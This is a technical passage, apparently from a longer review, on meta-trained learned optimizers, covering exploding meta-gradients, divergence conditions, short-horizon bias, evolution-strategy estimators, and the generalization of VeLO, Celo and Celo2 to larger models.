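Yom goes much further, concluding from the exploding product that gradient descent is unfit to produce systems that learn over long periods. Yom borrows an idea from chaos theory. If small shifts grow like e^(λt), a gradient is informative for only about 1/λ steps, which Yom calls the predictability horizon. For shifts that grow by 10% per step, the horizon is about 10 steps. In a demonstration, Yom repeatedly stretches and folds a line of points and estimates how two settings affect the points' average position, for which the exact answer is known. Over 10,000 steps, the backpropagated estimate grows towards infinity, while an estimate from random perturbations converges on the exact answer.

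The demonstration shows that backpropagation fails in a chaotic system, but a training run need not be chaotic. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues computed exact meta-gradients through thousands of training steps, for models with up to billions of parameters. With standard training set-ups, these meta-gradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful, as Yom would predict. The team then measured how abruptly the result of training changes when its settings change slightly, and altered the training procedure so that the result changes more smoothly. With the new meta-gradients, they chose training data better than existing methods did and found a learning-rate schedule as good as one from an exhaustive search.

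This is strong evidence that long runs don't have to produce useless meta-gradients, but it is less encouraging for learned optimizers. Engstrom and colleagues adjusted the data and settings of training runs that used hand-written rules, and they could choose a smooth training procedure. A learned optimizer starts as a random rule, and the outer loop must improve it while its runs are still erratic. Designers can at least start it in a more stable region. Metz and colleagues multiplied their 2019 optimizer's outputs by 0.001 because its first steps would otherwise have been far larger than those of any known optimizer, and *Celo2* gives stable meta-training as the reason for such small constants.

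### When the optimizer makes a model diverge

A good meta-gradient does not guarantee that the resulting optimizer will be safe to use. Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022), in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, study when an optimizer makes the model it trains diverge. They use a quadratic loss with many parameters, random noise in the position of its minimum, and a Hessian H. Their optimizer multiplies the gradient by a learned matrix P and adds an ordinary gradient step of size b, which nobody has to learn. Leaving out the noise, each update multiplies the model's parameters by

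A = I − (bI + P)H

An eigenvalue of the matrix A is the factor by which A stretches one of its characteristic directions. If every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in absolute value, repeated updates move the parameters towards the minimum. If any is larger than 1 in absolute value, the loss grows without limit in long runs.

Harrison and colleagues translate this into limits on the learned part. When P has real eigenvalues and can be broken down into independent directions, no eigenvalue of A exceeds 1 in absolute value as long as

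−b ≤ λ_min(P) and λ_max(P) ≤ 2/λ_max(H) − b

where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. The lower limit prevents the optimizer from moving uphill, and the upper limit prevents it from overshooting.

Suppose a one-dimensional problem has curvature 1 and the learned part is slightly wrong, with P = −0.1. Without a built-in step, the optimizer moves uphill and multiplies its distance from the minimum by 1.1 at every step. With a built-in step of b = 0.5, the factor is 0.6 and the run converges. However, the built-in step also lowers the largest safe value of P from 2 to 1.5. This matters because neural network training tends to drift towards the overshooting limit anyway.

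In this quadratic setting, an optimizer that makes the model diverge generally also produces exploding meta-gradients, because the loss after t steps contains A multiplied by itself 2t times. But meta-gradients can also explode when no run diverges, as in the example with two valleys. Better estimates of the meta-gradient therefore help an outer loop find a good optimizer, but they do not stop the finished optimizer from failing in a longer run or on a more sharply curved loss.

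### STAR

Harrison and colleagues applied their analysis to the 197-parameter optimizer that Metz and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2022. They called the new version STAR, for "stabilized through ample regularization". Its update has the form

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (s·u + r·d/v)

and differs from the original in three ways:

- **A built-in descent term.** The step u comes from a combination of Adam and another hand-written rule. The network can change its size through the positive multiplier s but cannot reverse it.
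- **Preconditioning.** The network also proposes a direction d with its own multiplier r, and STAR divides d by v, a running average of the gradient's size. In the quadratic model, a similar rescaling replaces λ_max(H) in the upper limit with its square root. At a curvature of 100 and without a built-in step, the largest safe value rises from 0.02 to 0.2.
- **Weight decay.** Meta-training constantly pulls the network's parameters towards zero, which limits how large the learned part of the update can become.

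The team meta-trained STAR and the original optimizer on 2,000-step runs of a small image classifier, using clothing images in one experiment and photographs in another. STAR learned faster and reached a lower loss. When the runs continued past 2,000 steps, the original optimizer diverged, while STAR stayed stable for almost 100 times as many steps as in meta-training.

STAR also helped on unfamiliar tasks. After meta-training only on the clothing classifier, it could train a language model with 175 times as many parameters for five times as many steps. The original optimizer diverged on this task and on the three others the paper highlights. With the right amount of weight decay, STAR performed about as well as Adam with a tuned learning rate, and occasionally much better.

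It is less clear how much the learned direction d contributed. Harrison and colleagues also tested an optimizer that kept the built-in step and its learned multiplier but dropped d. In the wider set of unfamiliar tasks, STAR beat this simpler optimizer on some and lost to it on others. Removing the built-in step generally made meta-training slower and its results worse, whereas removing the preconditioning had mixed effects on unfamiliar tasks. Much of STAR's reliability may therefore come from its hand-written part. STAR is useful for anyone who wants a dependable optimizer, but it is only weak evidence that meta-training can discover stable rules by itself.

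### When the model is another optimizer

Both instabilities are more dangerous when a learned optimizer trains another optimizer, because a bad update changes a rule that the new optimizer will apply at every step of every run. A bad update to an image classifier damages only that classifier, and later updates can often repair it.

In the quadratic example, suppose the trainer should set the new optimizer's step size to 1.95 but sets it to 2.05, an error of about 5%. After 100 steps, the correct step size would have reduced x from 1 to 0.006, but the wrong one has increased it to about 130. After 1,000 steps, x exceeds 10²¹. The losses from these runs determine the next meta-gradient, so the trainer's error makes its next input larger and noisier. Adam's rescaling limits the damage, but a learned optimizer isn't guaranteed to do the same unless its designers build in a similar safeguard.

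The trainer must also satisfy the stability condition, which at its level depends on the curvature of the new optimizer's final loss. In the quadratic example, with gradient descent as the trainer and runs of 100 steps, the largest stable outer learning rate is about 100,000 at a = 1.9, 0.0001 at a = 2 and 6 × 10⁻¹³ at a = 2.1. A rule that is stable on ordinary tasks can easily fail when the curvature changes this abruptly.

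This account fits both VeLO's divergence at full scale and the stabilizing effect of larger batches in the smaller test. But neither experiment traced the divergence to a particular update, so these results are only suggestive evidence for it.

Selection can interrupt this chain of errors by discarding optimizers that have gone wrong. Metz and colleagues credit the population in their 2021 experiment with stabilizing training as well as speeding it up. A built-in descent term might also help, because it would keep moving the new optimizer's parameters in a reasonable direction when the learned part of the trainer produces a bad update. STAR has such a term, but Harrison and colleagues meta-trained it with AdamW and clipped the meta-gradients, so their results do not show whether one STAR optimizer could train another.

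## Why does judging an optimizer by a short run favour the wrong one?

Meta-training takes thousands of outer steps, and each requires new evidence about how well the optimizer trains models. Huang and colleagues changed the optimizer after every 50 inner steps, so their 100,000 outer steps required 10 million inner steps for every pair of perturbed optimizers. If they had trained every model for 20,000 steps before each change, roughly the length of their language-model runs, the total would have been 4 billion. Short runs also make exploding meta-gradients less likely.

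Researchers therefore often judge an optimizer after a few hundred or a few thousand steps and hope it will also work in longer runs. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) showed that this can fail even when the outer loop finds the best optimizer for the short run. That optimizer tends to take steps that are much too small for a long run. They named this effect short-horizon bias.

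### A step that raises the loss and still wins

The bias already appears in a quadratic loss with some noise. Take one direction with curvature h, where the loss is (h/2)x² and the minimum is at x = 0. A gradient from a small batch of data is slightly wrong, as if the minimum were at some other point c. This point changes randomly from step to step, with mean zero and variance s². Gradient descent with step size a then gives

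x_new = x − ah(x − c) = (1 − ah)x + ahc

Let A be the expected value of x², which is the expected squared distance from the minimum. Squaring both sides and averaging removes the cross term, because c is independent of x and averages zero. This leaves

A_new = (1 − ah)²A + a²h²s²

The first term represents progress because it shrinks the remaining distance. The second is noise that the step adds, and it grows with the square of the step size. The direction contributes hA/2 to the expected loss, apart from a constant that no optimizer can change.

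Now take two directions, a steep one with curvature 1 and a shallow one with curvature 0.01. The model starts close to the minimum in the steep direction (A = 0.01) and far from it in the shallow one (A = 100), and the noise variance is 1 in both. The initial loss is 0.505, and the shallow direction accounts for 99% of it. The step size that minimizes the loss after a single step is

a = Σh²A / Σh³(A + s²) = 0.02 / 1.0101 ≈ 0.0198

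where each sum runs over the two directions. The table compares this choice with a step size about ten times larger.

| Steps taken | Loss with a = 0.0198 | Loss with a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 1 | 0.505 | 0.521 |
| 10 | 0.503 | 0.535 |
| 30 | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| 100 | 0.486 | 0.391 |
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.065 |

A judge who stops before step 30 picks the smaller step size. After 1,000 steps, the larger one has a loss five times lower.

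Large steps do their harm early, but their benefit appears late. In the steep direction, steps of 0.2 add so much noise that A rises from 0.01 to about 0.11, mostly within the first few steps. In the shallow direction, each large step removes 0.2% of the remaining distance and each small step removes 0.02%, so neither affects the loss much at first. After 1,000 steps, the large steps have cut the shallow direction's share of the loss by 98%, and the small steps have cut it by a third.

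Changing the step size partway through works better still. With 900 steps at 0.2 followed by 100 steps at 0.0198, the final loss is 0.019, because the noise in the steep direction fades quickly once the steps shrink. An outer loop that picks each step size to minimize the loss after that step alone would never find this schedule. Its step size would fall from 0.0198 to about 0.014, and the loss after 1,000 steps would be 0.36.

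Wu and colleagues ran a similar comparison with 1,000 directions and 250 steps, and chose the momentum as well as the learning rate. Choosing the best settings one step at a time gave a final loss of 63.86, compared with 42.19 for constant settings optimized for the whole run and 4.25 for a schedule optimized for the whole run. Under this schedule, the loss in the steepest directions hardly fell at first. The learning rate began to fall after 50 steps, and the total loss then dropped sharply.

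### Noise and uneven curvature

The bias needs both noise and uneven curvature. With only one direction, or with several that share the same curvature and noise, looking one step ahead is the best policy for a run of any length. This follows from the formula for A_new, in which a smaller A now always leads to a smaller A later, so accepting a worse loss now gains nothing. With two different curvatures, a single step size has to work for both directions, and the total loss no longer shows which direction is still far from its minimum.

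Without noise, small steps lose their immediate advantage. In the two-direction example, setting s² to zero raises the best first step from 0.0198 to 1.98. Wu and colleagues also cite an earlier result that an optimizer picking both the step size and the momentum one step at a time matches conjugate gradient on noise-free quadratic losses. No other sequence of step sizes and momenta can beat this classical method on such a loss.

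These exceptions suggest using larger batches to reduce the noise, and preconditioning, as in STAR, to even out the curvature. Wu and colleagues were hopeful about both but left open whether existing methods could go far enough. When they instead ignored the noise, by testing candidate learning rates on a single repeated batch of data, the chosen rates were so large that training became unstable.

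### Learning rates that fade too soon

To see whether real networks behave like the quadratic, Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier of handwritten digits with a learning rate that declines according to

αₜ = α₀ / (1 + t/5000)^β

An outer loop chose the schedule's initial rate α₀ and exponent β through repeated training runs of 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps. The β chosen with the shortest runs was more than 100 times larger than the β chosen with the longest. Over 20,000 steps of training, the schedule chosen at 100 steps led to a training loss more than a thousand times higher than the one chosen at 20,000. The differences in classification error were smaller, but the 100-step schedule still left the network badly undertrained.

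A large exponent β does little harm in the short run used to select it. To halve the learning rate within 100 steps, β must be about 35. If training continues to step 20,000, the same formula divides the learning rate by about 10²⁴, so the network stops learning long before then.

They also adjusted the learning rate and momentum during training, on the digit classifier and on a network for small photographs. Every 10 steps, an outer loop updated both settings using a five-step lookahead. The runs started from very different settings, but in all of them the learning rate soon became tiny and progress slowed. A constant, hand-tuned learning rate did much better.

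These experiments adjusted only two numbers, whereas a learned optimizer has hundreds or thousands. The team chose two so that they could optimize the short-run result almost perfectly and rule out a weak outer loop as the cause of failure. They expect learned optimizers to have the same problem, because an update rule can shrink its own steps over time without an explicit schedule. The hand-written rule Adagrad does this by dividing by a growing sum of past squared gradients.

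In some early trials, poor optimization in the outer loop left the settings stuck at values that happened to work well. Wu and colleagues warn that "it would be dangerous to rely on poor meta-optimization", because a better outer loop would then produce worse training. If self-application puts a stronger optimizer in the outer loop but the horizon stays short, the resulting optimizer will be closer to the best short-run optimizer and may do worse in long runs than the one a weaker trainer would have found.

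### Persistent evolution strategies

To avoid a full run for every update, researchers can split the run into segments and update the optimizer after each one. The simplest version, truncated evolution strategies, starts two perturbed copies of the optimizer from the same partly trained model, runs them for one segment and compares their losses. This doesn't remove the bias. Suppose a slightly larger step size raises the loss by 1 in the current segment but lowers it by 0.5 in each of the next nine. Over the whole run it lowers the total loss by 3.5, but the comparison includes only the increase of 1, because both copies start the next segment from the same model again.

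Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, let the two copies drift apart. For each pair, their method works as follows:

1. Start two training runs from the same untrained model, and set a running total ξ to zero.
2. Draw a random perturbation ε and train for one segment with φ + ε in the first run and φ − ε in the second.
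3. Add ε to ξ.
4. Multiply the difference between the two losses by ξ, average over many pairs, and use the result to update φ.
5. Draw a new ε and continue both runs from where they stopped. Reset the models and ξ only at the end of the full run.

With P pairs and perturbations of typical size σ, the estimate after segment k is

ĝₖ = (1 / 2σ²P) Σ ξₖ (Lₖ⁺ − Lₖ⁻)

where Lₖ⁺ and Lₖ⁻ are the losses of the two runs in that segment. Truncated evolution strategies would have only the latest ε in place of ξₖ. The loss in the tenth segment depends on all ten perturbations so far, since each of them helped shape the model. Multiplying by their sum credits each perturbation with its own effect, however long ago it occurred. The mismatched products, such as the third perturbation times the effect of the seventh, average out to zero.

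But they average out only over many samples, and until then they add noise. By the hundredth segment, ξ is a sum of 100 random perturbations and is typically ten times as large as any one of them. Vicol and colleagues measured the variance of the estimate on a small language model that read a 10,000-character text. As they cut the text into more segments, the variance first fell and then rose in proportion to the number of segments.

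The method also leaves a small error called hysteresis. The outer loop changes φ after every segment, so the partly trained models come from older versions of the optimizer. Small outer steps keep this error low, but they also slow meta-training.

In practice, the reduced bias was worth the extra noise. Vicol and colleagues repeated the experiment with the digit classifier and the same kind of learning-rate schedule, using 5,000-step runs split into segments of 10 or 100 steps. Truncated evolution strategies settled on poor schedules, while the persistent version found the region of good ones. When they meta-trained a learned optimizer in segments of only four steps, the persistent version also reached lower losses, and its results depended less on the optimizer's random starting parameters.

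In *Variance-Reduced Gradient Estimation via Noise-Reuse in Online Evolution Strategies*, Li, Harrison and colleagues (2023) then removed much of the added noise by drawing one perturbation at the start of a run and keeping it until the end. The loss difference now measures the effect of changing φ at every step, so there are no mismatched products. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that this method has the lowest variance of any in a family that includes Vicol's. In a test with an optimizer of 1,762 parameters, persistent evolution strategies took about five times as long to reach a loss that the new method reached early on. Evolution strategies on full 1,000-step runs took nine times as long, and the truncated version never reached that loss.

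Both methods correct the bias from splitting a run into segments, but neither lengthens the run. If meta-training runs end at step 2,000, the outer loop still gets no information about step 50,000.

### VeLO beyond its training range

Metz and colleagues, who developed VeLO, avoided segments by training each model to completion for every meta-gradient, and they judged VeLO by the final loss. Most earlier work had used the average loss over the run, which penalizes an optimizer for high loss early on. They found that optimizing for the final loss led to lower final losses, although the loss sometimes levelled off or even rose partway through training.

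VeLO receives the planned length of the run as an input and adapts to it. In runs planned for 1,000 to 10,000 steps, the loss fell steeply just before the end. On two example tasks, the size of VeLO's steps grew rapidly, shrank, grew slowly, and shrank again near the end. This final reduction, which nobody programmed, resembles the best schedules for the noisy quadratic. Meta-training can therefore discover a long-run strategy when it scores complete runs by their final results.

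For most of VeLO's meta-training, however, the longest runs had 20,000 steps. When the team tested this version on runs of up to 100,000 steps, it worked well on some tasks, but on others the loss rose and fell erratically. Training was more stable and gave better results when the team added up the gradients from 10 steps and applied VeLO once to the total, so that VeLO took only 10,000 steps in a run of 100,000.

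The other remedy was to continue meta-training on runs of 200 to 200,000 steps. Among the team's examples, this removed the instability on an image classifier and greatly improved results on two language models. It also slowed meta-training considerably, because the longest runs took ten times as many steps.

The fine-tuning let VeLO handle longer runs, but its performance relative to other optimizers still worsened as runs approached 200,000 steps, and worsened further beyond that. On a network that predicts properties of crystals, VeLO was far more effective than a tuned baseline for up to about 150,000 steps. At 200,000 steps or more, it fell behind the baseline and its own results got worse.

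In the noisy quadratic, Wu's outer loops chose learning rates that were too cautious, whereas VeLO became unstable in parts of a run that its meta-training had not covered. VeLO also did badly when a run continued past its planned end. In a test on 620 tasks, continuing without changing the planned length gave the worst final loss 52% of the time, and VeLO usually did better if the team changed that length to match the longer run. Longer meta-training runs help with both failures, but they take a lot of compute.

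### ELO: starting where training gets difficult

Meta-training normally starts every run from a randomly initialized model, so each run goes through the early steps and few get far. A common method draws run lengths between 100 and 2,000 steps on a logarithmic scale, so half of the runs end before step 450. Meta-training therefore keeps repeating the early steps long after the optimizer has learned to handle them well. Efficient long-horizon learning (ELO), a meta-training method from Huang and colleagues, gives the optimizer experience of late training without repeating the early steps each time.

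ELO stores a partly trained model in a resume buffer. After each run, the method finds the step with the lowest loss, after which training levelled off or diverged, and saves the model from that step. The next run starts from the saved model with a probability of 0.8 and from a random model otherwise. On average, four resumed runs follow each fresh start, so training can continue far beyond 2,000 steps although no single run is longer than that. In tests with different probabilities of resuming, the latest step reached was 5,153 at 0.1 and 91,221 at 0.9.

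ELO saves the running total ξ from persistent evolution strategies along with the model, so it still counts the effects of perturbations made before the restart. The buffer holds only one model, partly to avoid resuming from models trained by much older versions of the optimizer.

When Huang and colleagues used the buffer without any other change, the meta-gradients became large and noisy, and the resulting optimizer trained a language model poorly. A new learned optimizer makes large errors, and these accumulate over a long run.

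They solved this with supervision by an expert, a hand-designed optimizer such as Adam. At every inner step, both the expert and the learned optimizer propose an update, u_E and u_L, and the model moves by a mixture of the two:

θ_new = θ − [(1 − α)u_E + αu_L]

The weight α rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the course of meta-training. At first the expert does all the work, which keeps training stable, but the loss then carries no information about the learned optimizer. ELO therefore also scores the learned optimizer on how closely it imitates the expert:

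(1 − α)[0.7(1 − cos(u_E, u_L)) + 0.3 |‖u_E‖ − ‖u_L‖|] + α(task loss)

The cosine measures whether the two updates point the same way, and the second term compares their lengths. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 worked best in a search, so direction mattered more than length. By the end, only the task loss counts, not imitation, so the learned optimizer can surpass the expert.

Huang and colleagues applied ELO to two designs. One is a simple network from 2022 that processes each parameter separately, and the other is Celo2. Adam was the best expert for the simple design. For Celo2 it was Muon, which adjusts the update to a whole weight matrix so that a few directions don't dominate it. After meta-training, they used the optimizers to train two standard image networks on ImageNet for 50,000 steps:

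| Optimizer | Accuracy, ResNet-50 | Accuracy, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.8% | 74.0% |
| Simple design | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| Simple design with ELO | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2 | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.1% | 76.4% |

They also trained language models of three sizes for 18,000 to 19,000 steps each. Celo2 with ELO beat AdamW and the original Celo2 at all three sizes. It reached the lowest validation loss at 30 million parameters and also beat Muon at 124 million, but it fell behind Muon at 1.3 billion.

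The gains for the simple design are very large, but longer training probably doesn't explain all of them. On the 30-million-parameter language model, expert supervision without the buffer improved the simple design substantially. Adding the buffer improved it further, and this extra gain grew towards the end of the run, as expected if the buffer helps with late training. For Celo2, which was already strong, ELO added less than one percentage point on both image networks.

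The 124-million-parameter result is also not fully independent, because the team had used that model to choose the resume probability. In that search, a probability of 0.1 gave the lowest loss on image runs of 10,000 steps. Higher probabilities did better on the language model, which trained for about 19,000 steps, and the team settled on 0.8. The two tasks differ in more than length, but relying on the shorter one would have led to the wrong setting for the language model.

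### The step size is still a human choice

Researchers have largely solved the bias that comes from cutting runs into segments, though their methods add some variance. ELO also greatly reduces the compute needed to expose a learned optimizer to late training. Newer optimizers such as Celo2 can remain stable in runs much longer than any in their meta-training.

But these successes mostly avoid learning the step size, which is the decision that short-horizon bias distorts most. *Celo2* divides each learned update by its typical size, so the learned part controls only the direction, and the user sets the learning rate and its schedule. *Celo2* reports that an earlier version, Celo, also learned the schedule and failed to generalize to large tasks. Huang and colleagues likewise tried seven learning rates for each optimizer and lowered the rate along a preset curve. Such schedules build in what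 people have learned from watching many long runs. VeLO is the main example of an optimizer that learned its own step sizes for long runs, and this required full-length runs and an enormous amount of compute.

ELO also depends on people for its expert. Adam and Muon already work in long runs, so imitating them gives a new optimizer sensible long-run behaviour before the outer loop has any useful evidence. The finished optimizer can do better than its expert, as it did on the two smaller language models, but people still had to design the experts and find out which one suited each learned optimizer. A learned optimizer could in principle supervise the next one, but Huang and colleagues tested only hand-designed experts.

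Short-horizon bias probably does more harm when the task is to train another optimizer, because meta-gradients are much noisier than ordinary gradients. In the two-direction example, raising the noise variance from 1 to 100 lowers the best step size for a single step from 0.0198 to about 0.0002. A step size ten times larger is again better in the long run, but it takes about 2,700 steps to overtake the smaller one, rather than 30. For an optimizer in the outer loop, each of those steps requires a new set of training runs.

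## Why do learned optimizers lose their advantage on unfamiliar tasks and larger models?

A learned optimizer that stays stable through a long training run may still fail on a different kind of network, or on the same kind at a hundred times the size. Meta-generalization is ordinary generalization in which each training example is a whole task.

With N meta-training tasks f₁ to f_N, the outer loop minimizes

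(1/N) Σ fᵢ(θ*(fᵢ, φ))

where θ* again stands for the model's final parameters. Users care about a different average, taken over the tasks they will actually run. If N is small, the optimizer may fit the peculiarities of its few examples, and more tasks of the same sort will help. They will do much less for a user whose models are all larger than any in the collection.

Training tasks are also scarce and take a lot of computation. Metz and colleagues point out in their VeLO paper that researchers can't gather tasks from the internet the way they gather images and text. A single training run of 10,000 steps with batches of 128 images processes 1.28 million images, and evolution strategies need at least two such runs to learn anything from the task.

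### More tasks, up to a point

In 2020, Metz and colleagues tested how the number of meta-training tasks affects a learned optimizer's performance. They drew random subsets from their collection of around 6,000 tasks, meta-trained optimizers on each subset for about 10,000 outer steps, and compared them on the same held-out tasks. Optimizers trained on small subsets did poorly, and larger subsets led to lower losses and more consistent performance.

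The held-out tasks resembled the training tasks, so this experiment could not show how the optimizer performs on less similar ones. The team therefore trained simple image classifiers and varied their width, the batch size and the amount of data. The optimizer matched Adam with its best learning rate at widths and batch sizes somewhat beyond those used in meta-training. On colour photographs, though, it diverged as the settings moved further from that range. On a 35-layer network for ImageNet pictures, it did slightly worse than tuned hand-written rules.

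### VeLO

VeLO (2022) was an attempt to solve the problem by scaling up meta-training. It used about a thousand times as many tasks and a hundred times as much compute (roughly 4,000 months of TPU time) as the 2020 work. A program generated the tasks by choosing a type of network, a dataset, a loss function and details such as width and depth. The program then altered many of the tasks, for instance by changing the numerical precision.

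VeLO splits the work between two networks. The larger one is a recurrent network with 512 units, which runs once for each block of parameters, such as the weight matrix of a layer. Its inputs include summary statistics of the block and its gradients, the training loss, and the fraction of the run completed. It outputs the weights of a tiny network with two layers of four units, and this network computes the change to every parameter in the block. For a layer with a million weights, the larger network runs once per step and the tiny one runs a million times.

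The main benchmark had 83 tasks, each small enough to run on one processor in under an hour. VeLO was faster than Adam with the best of 15 learning rates on every task, and more than 16 times as fast on 14% of them. It also beat NAdamW on more than 85% of the tasks, although NAdamW had 1,000 tuning trials per task and VeLO had a single run.

These tasks resembled VeLO's meta-training, but some of the advantage carried over to less familiar ones. VeLO roughly matched heavily tuned NAdamW on networks that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes, a type absent from its meta-training. It also matched or beat the best of 20 Adam settings on five of six larger workloads from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. The exception was a graph network, which processes items and the links between them, in this case the atoms and bonds of molecules.

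VeLO also performed worse on larger models. On image models, it kept up with a carefully tuned Adam up to about 300 million parameters, then began to fall behind. Many training runs of a 100-million-parameter language model diverged because the signals inside the network grew until the arithmetic lost precision. A little weight decay prevented this but added a setting for the user to choose. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, VeLO was unstable even with weight decay, and did worse than an untuned hand-written rule that used a quarter of VeLO's batch size.

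The team's methods for limiting compute probably contributed to these failures. Some tasks took more than 1,000 times as long as others, so the team sampled the quick ones more often. Few tasks had even 25 million parameters. If signals grow dangerously large only in large models and long runs, meta-training on small tasks gives the outer loop no feedback that would help prevent it.

### An independent test

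Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) were much more critical in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*. They compared VeLO with five hand-written rules at default settings on four MLCommons workloads: classifying photographs, reconstructing medical scans, predicting clicks on advertisements, and the molecular graph network. For each workload, they set a target equal to the best optimizer's median performance after 75% of the budget, then recorded which optimizers reached it.

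| Optimizer | Training targets reached, time limit | Training targets reached, step limit | Validation targets reached, time limit | Validation targets reached, step limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| NAdamW | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| VeLO | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

VeLO was meta-trained to reduce training loss, but it did badly on that measure and performed best on validation data. Rezk and colleagues suggest that overfitting explains this. On several of these workloads, lowering the training loss eventually makes validation results worse, so an optimizer that trains less thoroughly can get better validation results. After the same number of steps on photographs, VeLO had more than twice Adam's training loss but a validation accuracy of 72.9%, against Adam's 69.8%. A baseline with optimized settings reached 77.4%.

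Several differences between the two evaluations help explain why they disagree:

- **The tasks.** Most of VeLO's best results came from small tasks like those in its meta-training. Rezk and colleagues chose workloads whose components VeLO had met often, but these were much larger problems.
- **The version of Adam.** In the 83-task comparison, the tuning of Adam covered only its learning rate. Rezk's Adam used default settings, but these included a learning rate that rose briefly and then declined, which often matters more than the exact starting value.
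- **The meaning of "faster".** Metz and colleagues took VeLO's final loss and asked how many steps Adam would need to match it. Loss curves flatten over time, so small differences in loss can turn into large speed-ups. If Adam's loss falls in proportion to t^−0.1, for example, a loss 13% lower counts as four times as fast.
- **The planned length.** VeLO's loss falls steeply just before the planned end of a run. Rezk's baselines finished lowering their learning rates at about 75% of the budget, which gave them an advantage in reaching a target early. But when Rezk and colleagues told VeLO to finish at 75% too, it still reached only one training target.

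Four workloads with three trials each are not much evidence, and individual results can change with the baseline. The graph network was VeLO's worst MLCommons workload in the original paper, yet in Rezk's test VeLO reached the lowest training loss on it. Still, the evaluations are compatible, since VeLO had a large advantage on small tasks close to its meta-training and no consistent advantage on large ones, where faster training would save the most money.

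### Making small tasks cover large ones

Meta-training on large models is too expensive for most researchers, so later work has tried to make optimizers meta-trained on small models work on larger ones. One approach is to calculate the effects of model size rather than have the optimizer learn them. Suppose a unit adds up n inputs, each of size 1, and the optimizer changes every incoming weight by a, with all the changes moving the unit's output in the same direction. The output then changes by na, so a step that is right for 128 inputs is eight times too large for 1,024.

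The maximal-update parameterization corrects for this by adjusting the initial weights and step sizes to each layer's width. For a hidden layer with Adam-like steps, it divides the step by n. Thérien and colleagues built this correction into learned optimizers in *μLO* (2024), which helped the optimizers generalize to wider and deeper models.

Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025), in *Celo*, instead made four tiny tasks behave like many. Their method, task augmentation, stores a network's weights w in a different scale. The optimizer works on θ = w/τ, and the network multiplies θ by a random number τ before using it. The network computes the same function as before, but it responds differently to training. The gradient for θ is τ times the gradient for w, and any change in θ becomes τ times as large in w. Gradient descent with step size a therefore moves the weights by

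Δw = −aτ² ∇f(w)

When τ ranges from 0.001 to 1,000, the effective step size varies by a factor of a trillion, so an optimizer that has only memorized a good step size for its four tasks will fail on most of these versions.

Moudgil and colleagues also meta-trained Celo in two stages. They first meta-trained a rule that chooses the update for each parameter, then froze it and meta-trained a small recurrent network to set the overall step size over time. Both stages together took 24 hours on one graphics processor. They scored Celo on each of 17 unfamiliar tasks by dividing tuned Adam's final loss by Celo's, so a score above 1 means Celo did better. They then averaged the middle half of the scores.

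| Optimizer | Meta-training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Small version of VeLO | Same four tasks, with augmentation | 1.00 |
| Celo without its learned schedule | Four tasks | 0.99 |
| Celo with both parts learned together | Four tasks | 0.89 |
| Celo | Four tasks | 1.20 |
| VeLO as released | 4,000 TPU-months | 1.41 |

Celo used a small budget much better than VeLO's design did. The released VeLO still scored higher on the 17 tasks, but it had been meta-trained on the distribution they came from, and all of them were unfamiliar to Celo.

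Celo was unstable on larger MLCommons workloads. When Moudgil and colleagues kept its learned schedule but replaced its learned update rule with Adam, the modified optimizer could train these models, although it performed worse than tuned baselines. This suggests that the update rule, rather than the schedule, failed at scale.

### Celo2: a tiny rule at 1.3 billion parameters

Celo2 (2026) leaves the size of the update to the user. If d is the learned network's proposed change to a block of n parameters, Celo2 applies

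Δθ = −η d / √(Σdᵢ²/n)

where η is the user's learning rate and the size of a typical change. If an unfamiliar model causes the network to propose changes 1,000 times too large, the division removes the error.

*Celo2* reports tests of this idea on a 30-million-parameter language model, using a simpler version of the optimizer. Normalizing the output lowered the final loss from 3.96 to 3.81. Adding normalization only after meta-training did not help, so the network had to learn with it. Removing task augmentation had a larger effect, raising the loss to 4.42.

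The full version also orthogonalizes the update to each weight matrix, a technique it takes from Muon. Any matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V describe pairs of directions and Σ holds the strength of the update along each pair. Often a few strengths are far larger than the rest. Orthogonalization makes them nearly equal by repeatedly applying the formula

x → 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

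to every strength x. Two strengths of 1 and 0.1 both end up at about 0.7 after five rounds. The computation needs only matrix multiplications, so it never has to find U and V. As a result, rare directions in the update get as much weight as common ones.

After 4.5 hours of meta-training on the same four image tasks as Celo, Celo2 trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters to a lower loss than tuned AdamW, while VeLO failed to generalize to this size. The paper describes the model as a million times larger than the training tasks, but the factor is about 540,000 by parameter count, because each image network has 2,410 parameters. Celo2 also reached VeLO's final loss on ImageNet in about half the steps, even though only VeLO's meta-training had included ImageNet.

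### Did Celo2 generalize by learning less?

Much of Celo2's success comes from parts of the optimizer that are no longer meta-learned. Normalization and the user determine the step size, Muon's method equalizes the update's strength across directions, and AdamW updates parameters that aren't matrices. The learned part also worked best when it was small. Eight units per layer gave a lower loss than 16 or 32, and removing an output that controlled the size of individual updates also helped.

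*Celo2* nearly isolates the effect of the learned network by testing a variant of Muon that orthogonalizes the network's output instead of a running average of gradients. On a language model with 124 million parameters, the variant finished with a loss of 3.3559, compared with 3.3564 for Muon. The variant was ahead for most of the run, but a final difference of 0.01% is too small to show that meta-training found a better rule. Standard Celo2 finished slightly behind Muon, at 3.3679.

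The learning rate the user chooses also matters a lot. Celo2's best learning rate was 0.000464 for the model with 30 million parameters and 0.00002 for the one with 1.3 billion, a 23-fold difference. People found these values by trying seven learning rates.

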